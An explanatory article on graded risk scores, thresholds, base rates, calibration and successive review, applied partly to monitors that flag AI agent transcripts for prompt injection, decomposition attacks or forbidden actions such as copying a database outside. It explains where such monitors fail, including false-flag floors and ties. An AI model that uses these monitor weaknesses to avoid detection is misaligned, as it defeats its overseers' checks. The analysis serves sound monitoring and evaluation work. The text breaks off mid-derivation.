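# Graded risk scores, adjustable thresholds and stopping rules in successive reviews

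## Scores, thresholds and the four kinds of successive review

A graded risk score is a number that a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) gives to each case to express how likely or how serious a violation is. Banks use such scores to pick out card payments for a fraud check, security teams use them on computer logs, and companies that run AI systems use them to find conversations in which someone misused the system or the system itself did something forbidden. All of them have far more cases than people can read, so they rank the cases by score and decide how far down the list to look.

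A graded score lets reviewers set their own cut-off and change it as they learn, whereas a classifier that returns only yes or no uses a cut-off its builder chose.

### Cases, scores and flags

A case is the unit that reviewers judge, such as a transcript, account, transaction or document. The choice of unit affects every figure that follows. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations, cites a count of 53 affected papers among 4,841 at NeurIPS 2025, about 1.1%. For a tool that checks references one at a time, the rate is much lower, because a paper with one bad reference usually has many good ones.

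The threshold is the lowest score that sends a case to review, and a flag is the yes-or-no result of comparing a case's score with the threshold. For example, in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had language models rate the suspiciousness of AI agents' transcripts from 1 to 10. The operator adjusts the threshold according to how many false flags human reviewers can handle.

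Four rates describe the result. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real violations. The detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of real violations that are flagged. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. People often confuse the last two because both concern false flags, but the denominator is all harmless cases for the false positive rate and all flagged cases for precision.

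Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are violations, and a score that runs from 0 to 100.

| Score | Transcripts | Violations | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |
| 60 to 79 | 9,089 | 30 | 9,059 |
| Below 60 | 989,911 | 10 | 989,901 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 999,900 |

With the threshold at 80, reviewers receive 1,000 transcripts. The detection rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is 940 out of 999,900, or 0.094%. Precision is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

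With the threshold at 60, they receive 10,089 transcripts, which contain 90 of the violations and 9,999 harmless cases. The detection rate rises to 90% and the false positive rate to 1%, while precision falls to 0.9%. Finding the extra 30 violations takes 9,089 more readings, about 303 per violation, compared with about 17 for each of the first 60.

A real operator could not fill in the column of violations without having someone read all one million transcripts. Reviewers instead estimate these rates from a calibration set, a collection of labelled cases set aside for this purpose, and the table leaves out the errors in those estimates.

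### The operating points that one score offers

Each threshold gives a detection rate and a false positive rate, and this pair is called its operating point. A score's ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection theory) plots the operating points for all its thresholds, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis.

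In *ROC Analysis*, Flach (2016) draws the curve without choosing any threshold. He sorts the labelled cases from the highest score to the lowest and goes down the list, moving one step up for each violation and one step right for each harmless case. In his example of ten positive and ten negative cases, a threshold of 0.65 flags six positives and one negative. Lowering it to 0.5 flags one more positive and two more negatives. Lowering the threshold can never reduce the share of positives or negatives flagged, because every case already flagged stays flagged.

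For the million transcripts, the curve starts in the bottom left corner, where nothing gets a flag. It climbs almost vertically to a detection rate of 60% at a false positive rate of 0.094%, then bends and reaches 90% at 1%. From there it runs nearly flat to the top right corner, where every transcript gets a flag. The steepness of each stretch is the share of violations in that band of scores divided by the share of harmless cases in it. That ratio is about 638 for the top band, 33 for the middle one and 0.1 for the bottom one. A score of 65, which falls in the middle band, is therefore real evidence of a violation in this example, even though only one transcript in 303 in that band is a violation.

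Moving the threshold means moving along this curve, so detecting more at the same false positive rate requires a better score. Readers can therefore learn very little from a detection rate quoted alone. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, refitted the same detector to four review budgets, where a budget is the number or share of cases that reviewers can examine. The detector caught 26% of the fraud at a budget of 1%, 44% at 5%, 44% at 10%, and 69% at 20%.

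A coarse score also leaves gaps in the curve. If many harmless cases share the highest possible score, every threshold that flags anything flags all of them. One of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested on prompt injection (instructions hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email) had a false positive rate of at least 63% at every threshold that flagged anything. A team that can review only 10% of harmless traffic would have no usable threshold for that monitor.

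A common summary of the whole curve is the area under it (AUC or AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly drawn violation scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless case, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score in the example has an AUC of about 0.95 if ties count as half. Despite this high AUC, 94% of the flags are false at the stricter threshold and 99% at the looser one.

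### Why most flags are false when violations are rare

The ROC curve does not contain the base rate. Its two axes are shares of violations and shares of harmless cases, each taken separately, and they stay the same whether violations make up half the cases or one in ten thousand. Precision mixes the two groups, so it needs to know how large they are. Write *b* for the base rate, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false positive rate:

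precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

At the threshold of 60, *b* is 0.0001, *D* is 0.9 and *F* is 0.01. The numerator is 0.00009, and the second term of the denominator is 0.009999, more than a hundred times as large, so the precision is 0.9%. Precision is this low because violations are rare. The review flags about 90 of the 100 violations, but it also flags about 9,999 of the 999,900 other transcripts. If one transcript in ten were a violation, the same operating point would give a precision of 91%.

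In odds form, the number of true flags for each false one equals the odds of a violation before any score, here 1 to 9,999, multiplied by *D*/*F*. For half of all flags to be true, the detection rate would have to be 9,999 times the false positive rate. At a detection rate of 60%, that allows 60 false flags among 999,900 harmless transcripts, or about one in 16,700. The threshold of 80 produces 940 false flags.

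An early statement of this point for automated monitoring is that of Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which he expanded for a journal in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He credited the idea behind the approach to work by Matthews from 1996 and 1997. "Base-rate fallacy" is the name for the human habit of ignoring the base rate when judging such probabilities by intuition. Axelsson introduced it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. (The threshold of 60 in the example above is almost the same case.)

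Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each. Treating ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and two true ones, for a precision of about 2%. The detection rate mattered much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70%, with the false positive rate held at 1 in 100,000, only reduced precision from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the limit on such systems was their ability to suppress false alarms.

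The arithmetic doesn't depend on his frequencies, which he said were assumptions, or on his claim that a security officer would soon learn to ignore an alarm that is mostly wrong. That claim was also an assumption. He knew of no experiments on it in computer security and relied on studies of plant control rooms, which seemed to him to show that operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

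Recent measurements on AI systems show the same effect at base rates much higher than one in 10,000. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) took a detector with an area under the curve of 0.879 and fixed its threshold on training data. They calculated that if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases in the published evaluations they audited, so precision figures from those tests would badly mislead anyone facing rarer attacks. In *HALLMARK*, one model used as a citation checker had a precision of 4.0% at a 2% base rate.

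*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for AI agents that go off course, reports a precision of about 60% for its best detector, which catches 95.4% of violations at a false positive rate of 5.6%. That precision assumes that 8.1% of cases are violations, as in the test set. If one case in 10,000 were a violation, the same two rates would give roughly one true flag in 590. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the system and on what counts as a violation, and there is little evidence on real rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) also calculates precision at 8%, but it takes that figure from the rate of malicious user queries and acknowledges that the rate of bad behaviour by the model is a different quantity.

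The false positive rate depends on what the harmless cases look like, although the formula treats it as fixed while the base rate varies. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues examined flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", a separate class of harmless sessions in the test data that it more easily mistook for attacks. At the same 2% base rate, its precision was 11.7% against the ordinary sessions alone and 3.9% against the hard negatives alone. A team whose users do a lot of legitimate but suspicious-looking work should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

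A score with 6% precision can still be useful. A reviewer who picks transcripts at random finds a violation once in 10,000 readings, while one who reads only those scored 80 or more finds one in about 17. But the precision is too low to treat a flag as a verdict. It may be tolerable for 94% of flags to be false if a flag only sends a transcript to a reader, but if each flag automatically suspended an account, 940 of every 1,000 suspensions would be wrongful.

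### Four kinds of successive review

One flag is rarely conclusive, so review usually takes more than one step. "Successive review" can mean four different procedures, and advice that suits one can be wrong for another.

**Stages of increasing cost.** A cheap check examines every case and passes some to a more expensive check, which may pass some on again, perhaps finally to a human expert. An operator might send the 10,089 transcripts scored 60 or more to a stronger model, then send a person only those the model finds suspicious. The decision at each stage is which cases to pass on. Later stages cannot catch a violation that an earlier stage drops, however good they are.

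**Evidence accumulating about one case.** The case stays the same while the information about it grows, as when an account sends new messages every day. The decision is whether to act now, clear the case or keep watching. The monitors of Pramod and colleagues work this way within a single transcript. They issue a new score as the conversation proceeds and flag the transcript at the first message whose score reaches the threshold. Some of the attacks in their test consist of requests that look innocent one by one, so judging the first message alone would miss them. But a flag raised after the agent has carried out the harmful task is too late to prevent it. An older example from computer security is *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, which starts from the base-rate problem (hackers are so rare that one signal may not make a user more likely than not to be a hacker) and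 proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or on none.

**Reading down a ranked queue.** Reviewers take a fixed collection of cases, sort it by score and read from the top. They don't need to set a threshold in advance, but they must decide when to stop, and the score at which they stop becomes the effective threshold. In the example, a team that stops after 1,000 transcripts has found 60 violations and does not know that 40 remain.

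This kind of queue requires all the cases to be there at the start. Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*, studied payments that an inspector must check on arrival or not at all. They used the result of picking the highest scores from the whole day's batch as an upper limit on what any method could detect with a given number of inspections. A fixed threshold can be too low, so that the day's inspections run out before the worst payments arrive, or too high, so that some inspections go unused. A threshold that changed with the time of day and the number of inspections left came very close to the upper limit on their fraud data.

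**Repeated rounds with a changed threshold.** A round is one complete pass of review over a population. After each round, the reviewers use what they found to decide whether to move the threshold, and where to. The moving threshold of Hassanzadeh and colleagues is different because it depends on the time and the remaining budget, not on the results of the inspections. Repeated rounds also differ from a chain of stages, since a later round can recover cases that an earlier one left out. A team that kept its scores can lower the threshold from 80 to 60 over the same million transcripts and read only the 9,089 above 60 that it has not yet seen. If it applies the new threshold to next month's transcripts instead, it has to read everything above 60, about 10,000 cases if the traffic is similar.

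That decision is hard because the team learns a great deal from the first round about scores of 80 and above, but almost nothing directly about the rest. After confirming 60 violations in 1,000 readings, the team could find none, 30 or 300 more in the next band.

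## Producing a score that can be thresholded

A team whose classifier returned only flags could not lower its threshold from 80 to 60. To review lower-risk items, it would have to rerun the classifier with a different setting or get a new one.

### What a yes-or-no flag discards

Suppose the builder of the classifier for the million transcripts had fixed the threshold at 60 and delivered only the flags. Reviewers would receive 10,089 transcripts, 90 of them violations. If they had time to read only 1,000, they would have to pick at random and would find about 9 violations. With the scores, they could read the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts and find 60 violations.

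Fixing the threshold at 80 would suit this team better until its budget grew. The team would then have no way to choose which additional transcripts to read, because the other 40 violations are among 999,000 transcripts all labeled "no". Reading those at random would find one violation in about 25,000.

Storing scores takes fewer resources than producing them. Pramod and colleagues had every monitor score each transcript to the end, without stopping at the first flag, and saved the results. They could then apply any threshold or budget to the saved scores without calling a model again. An operator can reuse the scores in this way after changing the budget or making the same rule stricter or looser. If the operator forbids something the scores never measured, the transcripts have to be scored again.

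### Getting a number from a language model

Many safety classifiers are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". Before such a model produces a word, it computes a number called a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it could produce next. A higher logit makes the token more likely. The logits of the two possible answers contain the information that the answer itself drops. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, turned them into a score with this formula, where *u* is the logit of "unsafe" and *s* is the logit of "safe":

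score = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*))

The score lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the difference between the two logits. If *u* exceeds *s* by 0.1, the score is 0.52, and if it exceeds *s* by 5, the score is 0.99. The model would most likely answer "unsafe" in both cases. Pramod and colleagues used a variant for Qwen3Guard, a moderation model that can also answer "controversial". They added half the probability of that answer to the probability of "unsafe" and divided the sum by the total probability of all three answers.

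This method needs no extra model calls, but the operator must be able to access the token probabilities. The result measures how strongly the model favours one word over another, which may differ from the chance that the case is a violation.

An operator can instead ask the model for a number, using a rubric (a written description of what each grade means). Pramod and colleagues had their main monitors write two or three sentences of reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10. For the models they ran themselves, the researchers averaged five answers, which raises the number of possible scores from 10 to 46. When asked for longer reasoning, one model produced 49 to 80 times as much output, and its area under the ROC curve rose by 0.013 to 0.036. Another model produced 38 to 113 times as much output, and its area fell slightly.

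Recent results differ on how many grades to offer. *PersistBench* (2026) compared rubrics of 5 to 10 points and found that three judge models agreed with each other most on the 5-point rubric, though the trial had only 30 samples. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that going from 3 points to 5 improved reliability modestly, and that going to 7 brought no consistent gain. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models' scores matched people's most closely on a scale from 0 to 5.

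Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that ratings on finer scales were closer to human ratings. They had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and converted all ratings to a range of 1 to 7. The average distance from the human rating was 0.44 points on scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, compared with 0.55 on two scales with seven grades. Part of the conflict comes from what each study measured. If only exact matches count as agreement, judges who give 71 and 72 disagree, and such small differences are more likely on scales with more grades. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 5-point rubric in *PersistBench* also had the smallest spread relative to its length. A threshold depends on the order of the cases and their distance from the cut-off, so the distances Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured seem more relevant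 here than exact agreement.

### Scores for probability and scores for severity

A score can express how likely a case is to be a violation or how serious the violation would be. For example, one transcript might show a user getting an AI agent to write an insulting message to a colleague. This almost certainly breaks the rule on harassment, so its probability is 95%, but its severity is only 25 out of 100. Another might show an agent copying a customer database to an outside address. The owner may have arranged this as a backup, so the probability of a violation is 40%, but the severity would be 90. The insult would come first in a queue sorted by probability but second in one sorted by severity.

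Multiplying the two numbers gives 24 for the insult and 36 for the database, so the database ranks first. But multiplying treats a severity of 90 as 3.6 times as bad as one of 25, and few rubrics are written to support such ratios. An operator who stores both numbers can decide later how to rank the cases.

Real scores often mix severity and probability. Ding and colleagues describe their score as a measure of severity, but their rubric for user prompts adds points when the user's intent is clear and subtracts points for vague wording. Both adjustments partly reflect probability. Under the same rubric, the judge also gives a separate confidence between 0 and 1. The model they trained on the resulting scores writes out its reasoning, then gives a category and a single risk score, but no confidence. Users can't tell from that score alone whether a violation is mild or is serious but uncertain.

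### FlexBench and the cost of a fixed policy

Ding and colleagues built a benchmark, FlexBench, to test whether moderators (classifiers that screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers) can cope with a change of policy. It has 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 pairs of a prompt and a response, with seven categories of harm such as violence and privacy. Each item has one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Three levels of strictness then determine what counts as unsafe:

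| Level | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Benign | Low to extreme | 50% |
| Moderate | Benign, low | Moderate to extreme | 37.5% |
| Loose | Benign to moderate | High, extreme | 25% |

The next table gives F1 scores, in percent, on user prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and detection rate *D*, 2*PD* / (*P* + *D*), so it is high only if both are high. The first row gives the score a moderator would get by flagging everything, calculated from the shares of unsafe items.

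| Moderator | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| FlexGuard, default thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| FlexGuard, fitted thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard output words such as "safe" and "unsafe" rather than a graded score. Ding and colleagues computed scores for them from the logits of those two answers and chose a new threshold for each strictness level on a separate validation set. Qwen3Guard's F1 still fell by 19.2%, or 16 points, from the strict to the loose level. Ding and colleagues highlight this drop, although WildGuard's was larger, at about 25%.

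Qwen3Guard scored higher at the loose level with an adjusted threshold than in its built-in strict mode, where it scored only 54.8. But training a moderator to separate safe from unsafe content under one policy does little to teach it to rank extreme content above low-risk content, so there may be no looser threshold that works well.

Much of the 19.2% could also be due to a difference in the base rate of unsafe items. A moderator with a detection rate of 83% and a false positive rate of 17% has an F1 of 83 when half the items are unsafe, but 71 when a quarter are. F1 alone therefore can't measure how much worse a moderator became at telling safe items from unsafe ones. Pramod and colleagues avoided F1 for this reason.

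### How FlexGuard learns its score

Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard, a moderator that gives a score from 0 to 100. Public training data mostly has only safe and unsafe labels, so they had a stronger language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score the items of two public datasets against a rubric with 20-point tiers. They then rescaled each score to fit the item's original label, from 0 to 40 for safe items and from 40 to 100 for unsafe ones. A raw score of 50 becomes 20 if the label is safe and 70 if unsafe. On a sample of 1,000 items, the rescaling raised the scores' agreement with human annotators from 69.9% to 72.1% for prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% for responses.

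They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate the judge's written reasoning and scores. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and earns rewards for better answers. The model gained 1 point for the right category of harm and lost 1 for a wrong one. The reward for its score fell linearly from 2 points for an exact match to −2 for the largest possible error. With a target of 80, for example, the largest error is 80, so an answer of 60, which is off by 20, earns 1 point.

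The default thresholds are 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose, the borders between tiers in the rubric. A team with labelled examples of its own policy can instead try every threshold and keep the one with the highest F1. Tuning on the validation set mattered most for responses at the loose level, raising F1 on the test items from 77.0 to 82.4. At the moderate level, the defaults were slightly better.

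With fitted thresholds, FlexGuard averaged 81.8 on prompts and 80.3 on responses over the three levels, compared with its rivals' best averages of 77.3 and 77.8. (The paper reports a 9.64% lead over GPT-5 on responses, but its averages of 80.29 and 77.43 give a lead of 3.7%.) The advantage mostly disappeared on older public benchmarks with a single set of labels. There, FlexGuard averaged 84.0 on prompts, just behind the moderator BingoGuard at 84.4, and led on responses by less than a point.

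Ding and colleagues' comparison of training methods gives the best evidence for what produced the gain. On responses, a version trained only on safe and unsafe labels averaged 64.6. A version trained on continuous scores, drawn at random from a high range for unsafe items and a low range for safe ones, averaged 58.5. Using scores from the rubric raised the average to 75.3, and compressing those scores to fit the labels raised it to 77.7. Continuous scores alone therefore did not improve the average, and the gain came from training data that distinguished degrees of severity.

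FlexGuard will probably perform less well in practice than on FlexBench. Half of FlexBench is benign, whereas nearly all real traffic is, so its F1 scores are a poor guide to precision in use. The severity labels are also hard to agree on. A language model proposed them and human annotators corrected them, and the two agreed on only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. FlexGuard's training scores came from the same kind of rubric as the benchmark's labels, which probably favours it over moderators trained on other definitions. All the data is in English.

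The comparison with rival models also has flaws. As printed in the paper, the instructions given to GPT-5 and Doubao-1.8 for judging prompts state the same rule for the strict and moderate levels, so those models may not have been told which policy to apply. The threshold search lowered WildGuard's score on responses at the moderate level from 77.54 to 54.55, exactly the score it would get by flagging everything.

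### Ties at the top of the scale

Even a well-trained score is hard to use if many harmless cases tie at the highest possible value. Pramod and colleagues call the share of harmless cases at that value the saturation floor, φ. Any threshold that flags anything flags all of these cases, so its false positive rate is at least φ. A team that can tolerate a rate of at most α therefore has no usable threshold if φ is larger than α.

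They measured it for 14 monitors running on one model, Gemma 4. At an α of 10%, four of the 14 had no usable threshold on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and nine had none on prompt injection. At an α of 2%, their three main monitors had a usable threshold in only one of the six combinations of monitor and attack.

The area under the curve can hide this problem. One monitor had an area of 0.907 on decomposition attacks, but it gave 15% of harmless transcripts the top score. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored each message with a single whole number, had an area of about 0.945 on a smaller sample. At a threshold of 9 it flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, and at 10 it flagged none of them but caught only 55% of attacks. Because the scores were whole numbers, a team that could tolerate flagging 10% of harmless transcripts had no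 threshold to use between those two.

When violations are rare, even much smaller ties matter. If 5% of the harmless transcripts in the example of one million had a score of 100, the smallest possible queue would contain 49,995 false flags. Limiting false flags to 940 requires φ to be at most 0.094%. Pramod and colleagues evaluated their monitors on 525 and 853 harmless transcripts, where 0.094% is less than one transcript, so tests of that size can't establish that φ is low enough.

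A finer score sometimes breaks the ties. On decomposition attacks, moderators scored from their token probabilities put few harmless transcripts at the top. Averaging five answers helps only if the answers differ, and it did not fix the injection monitor with a floor of 63%. That monitor produced ties because it rated the intent of the whole conversation, and every conversation in the test contained an injected instruction, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignored it. When the same model rated the agent's current action instead, the area under the curve rose from 0.521 to 0.985, and the monitor caught 99.7% of attacks within the 10% limit.

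Having few distinct scores can also result from a software fault. One model often used up its output allowance on reasoning before it reached a score, and the program recorded the lowest score whenever this happened. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and the area under the curve fell to 0.5. Counting distinct scores needs no labelled data, so it's worth doing before any other test.

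### Checking what the numbers mean

A probability score is calibrated if the share of violations among cases with a given score matches that score, so about 70% of cases scored 0.7 should be violations. Ranking and calibration are separate properties. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 leaves the order and the ROC curve unchanged, but it changes a score of 0.7 to 0.49.

The score in the running example ranks transcripts well but would be badly calibrated if read as a percentage. Violations make up 6% of transcripts scored 80 or more and 0.33% of those scored 60 to 79. An operator can check calibration by sorting labelled cases into score bands and comparing each band's average score with its share of violations. Replacing each score with the observed share in its band corrects the probabilities but gives every case in a band the same value, so the operator should keep the original score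 for ranking.

Expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps between score and observed share, weighted by the number of cases in each band. It can be misleading when violations are rare. If the score were 85% in the top band, where the true share is 6%, this gap would add only 0.0008 to the average, because the band contains one transcript in 1,000. The bands that reviewers will read therefore need separate checks.

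Those checks take a lot of labels. A reviewer who reads 300 random transcripts from the band of 60 to 79 will find one violation on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none. A random sample of the whole million would be even less useful, since most samples of 1,000 contain no violations. Sampling each band separately and weighting the results by the size of the band works better.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.9 is correct on a test set in which half the cases are violations, so the odds that a case with that score is a violation are 9 to 1. If one case in 10,000 is a violation in real use, the odds fall to 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. This correction assumes that violations and harmless cases otherwise look the same in the test set and in real use.

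A severity score of 70 out of 100 doesn't correspond to any share of violations, so severity scores need a different test. Reviewers can check whether the scores rank cases in the same order as people do. Ding and colleagues compared their judge's scores with the five human tiers and found rank correlations of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses, where 1 would mean the same order. They call scores "calibrated" when they have been adjusted to fit the safe and unsafe labels, which is a weaker property than calibration as defined here.

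Scores need to be checked again after any change to the model, the prompt or the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points on their 1-to-7 range, or about 15 points out of 100. A scale from −3 to 3 made models rate toxicity too high, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. With a fixed threshold, such a shift changes how many of the same cases are flagged.

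### The case for a yes-or-no answer

People and models tend to agree more on yes-or-no judgments than on grades. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, compared human and model judgments of whether a report met specific criteria. Agreement, measured as F1 averaged over the possible answers, was 0.72 to 0.76 when judges could answer only yes or no, and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. Some of that gap is expected, because a third option gives judges another way to disagree. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which splitting graded ratings into yes-or-no questions significantly improved agreement between raters.

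Comparisons of yes-or-no and graded criteria are often weak evidence about format, because the questions differ too. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model matched the reference answer on 87% of factual yes-or-no criteria but only 44.4% of graded criteria. On the graded criteria, it avoided the middle grades but was within one grade of the reference 87.3% of the time. *Autorubric* does not recommend yes-or-no criteria as a universal default, because its two formats covered different criteria.

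A fixed rule is also easier to audit. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's answers with trusted labels and reporting its false accepts and false rejects for each line of a checklist, so a team knows which lines to rewrite. An operator can tell a suspended user which line they broke, which is easier than explaining why a score of 83 led to a suspension when 79 would not have.

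Fine scales can also suggest precision that the model lacks. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels while keeping their descriptions, then converted the answers back. If judges went only by the descriptions, this would change nothing beyond their usual random variation. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement with the original scores was never better than that of a repeat run, and the renumbering affected every judge to some degree. FlexGuard's printed example reaches a score of 94 by adding bonuses to a base of 80, even though the rubric behind its training allows only bases of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. A reviewer shouldn't read much into the difference between 94 and 91.

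Yes-or-no questions still involve a threshold, despite these good reasons to use them, because the model has to decide how much evidence is enough for a "yes". Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models judge whether answers to difficult questions were correct, and accuracy averaged 96.5%. They also measured leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points with more detailed prompts and differed by up to 56.1 points between models. Judges with similar accuracy thus differed greatly in their balance of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and an operator who stored only their answers could not adjust that balance afterwards.

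A checklist can combine the two formats. The survey describes SedarEval, a grading method that adds points for some items and deducts them for others. Reviewers can audit each answer, and the total ranks the cases. But the total has few possible values (ten equally weighted questions give only eleven), so a team should check for ties among the highest-scoring cases before relying on the total.

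## Setting the first threshold

Once every case has a score, the operator has to decide how far down the ranking reviewers should read. It can have them read every case for which the expected benefit exceeds the cost, limit the share of harmless cases that get a flag, or send reviewers as many of the highest-scoring cases as they have time for. Google Cloud's *Best practices for your investigation process*, a guide to a product that scores bank customers for money-laundering risk, calls the last approach "capacity led". It contrasts this with a "risk led" threshold, which the bank chooses by testing the scores on past cases and keeps the same from month to month.

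If traffic doubles to 2,000,000 transcripts with the same mix of scores and violations, 2,000 transcripts will score 80 or more. Keeping the threshold at 80 would still detect 60% of violations but require twice as many readings. A team that can read only 1,000 transcripts would cover half of those above the threshold, and its detection rate would fall to about 30% if the violations are spread evenly among them.

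### Reading a case only if it pays

The cost rule suits an operator that can put rough figures on a miss and on a review. Let *p* be the probability that a case is a violation, *c* the cost of a review, *L* the loss from a miss and *d* the share of violations that a reviewer recognises. Leaving the case unread costs *pL* on average. Reading it costs *c*, plus *p*(1 − *d*)*L* for violations that the reviewer overlooks. Reading is therefore cheaper if

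*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *c*/(*Ld*)

If a review costs $20, a miss costs $10,000 and reviewers recognise 80% of violations, a transcript is worth reviewing when its chance of being a violation is above 20/8,000, or 0.25%. In the band of scores from 60 to 79, 0.33% of transcripts are violations, so reading the band is worthwhile: it costs $181,780 and prevents losses of $240,000. If a review costs $50, the threshold rises to 0.625%, and reading the band costs $214,450 more than it saves.

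An operator that looked only at the total would miss this loss. At $50 a review, reading every transcript scored 60 or more costs $504,450 and prevents losses of $720,000, a net gain of $215,550. Reading only those scored 80 or more would gain $430,000 after review costs, because the band below them loses $214,450. The operator therefore has to apply the rule to the next band down, not to the whole queue.

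The rule requires real probabilities, so the operator must first check the share of violations in each band. These checks can't settle close decisions. To distinguish a share of 0.33% from a bar of 0.25% with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 transcripts, but the band has only 9,089. However, a wrong decision this close to the bar costs only about $6 per transcript. A change in the base rate also changes the probabilities but not the bar. If violations became half as common, the share in the band would fall to about 0.17%, and reading it would no longer be worthwhile even at $20 per transcript.

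Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that extracts figures from invoices and bank statements. If *q* is the probability that an extracted value is correct and *r* is the probability that it is wrong after a review, a person should check the value when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

Since the probability of an error is *p* = 1 − *q*, this is the same as *p* > *r* + *c*/*L*. If reviewers miss a share 1 − *d* of errors and introduce none, *r* equals *p*(1 − *d*) and the two rules are identical. They differ if *r* is the same for every case, for example because reviewers sometimes replace correct values with wrong ones. If *r* is 0.2% and a review costs $20, the probability of an error must exceed 0.4% to justify a review, and in the band of 60 to 79 it does not.

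The simpler rule also ignores the harm reviewers do when they mistake a harmless case for a violation. Nearly everything they read is harmless, so even a low error rate matters. If they judged 1% of harmless cases to be violations and each mistake cost $5,000, an average reading would cost about $50 more, and the threshold would rise from 0.25% to about 0.87%.

Lonkar points out that no single probability threshold is best for cases with very different losses. The threshold for reviewing a suspected insult is 5% if missing one costs $500, while the threshold for a suspected database theft is 0.025% if missing one costs $100,000. The operator can convert severity scores into rough losses and then rank cases by probability times loss (*p* × *L*).

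### Capping the false positive rate

Many operators can't put a figure on the harm from a miss and don't know the base rate. They can still choose a threshold by capping the false positive rate, which requires only harmless cases, and those are plentiful. A cap suits flags that do harm by themselves, such as those that automatically delay a payment. It controls workload poorly, because a 1% cap on the million transcripts still allows 9,999 false flags.

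The obvious method, choosing the threshold that 1% of a sample of harmless cases exceed, often gives a true false positive rate above 1% because the sample may have unusually low scores. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method with a 5% cap on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 cases, about half of them harmless. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

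They solve this by aiming for a stricter threshold, with a margin that depends on the sample size. The operator scores *n* harmless cases that were not used to train the classifier, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and flags a new case only if its score is above the *k*-th of them (an "order statistic"). The operator still has to choose *k*.

Let *α* be the cap, and imagine the ideal threshold, which a share *α* of all harmless cases exceed. The chosen score breaks the cap only if it lies below this ideal threshold, and then at least *k* of the *n* scores must lie below it too. Each score does so with probability 1 − *α*, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The chance of breaking the cap is therefore at most

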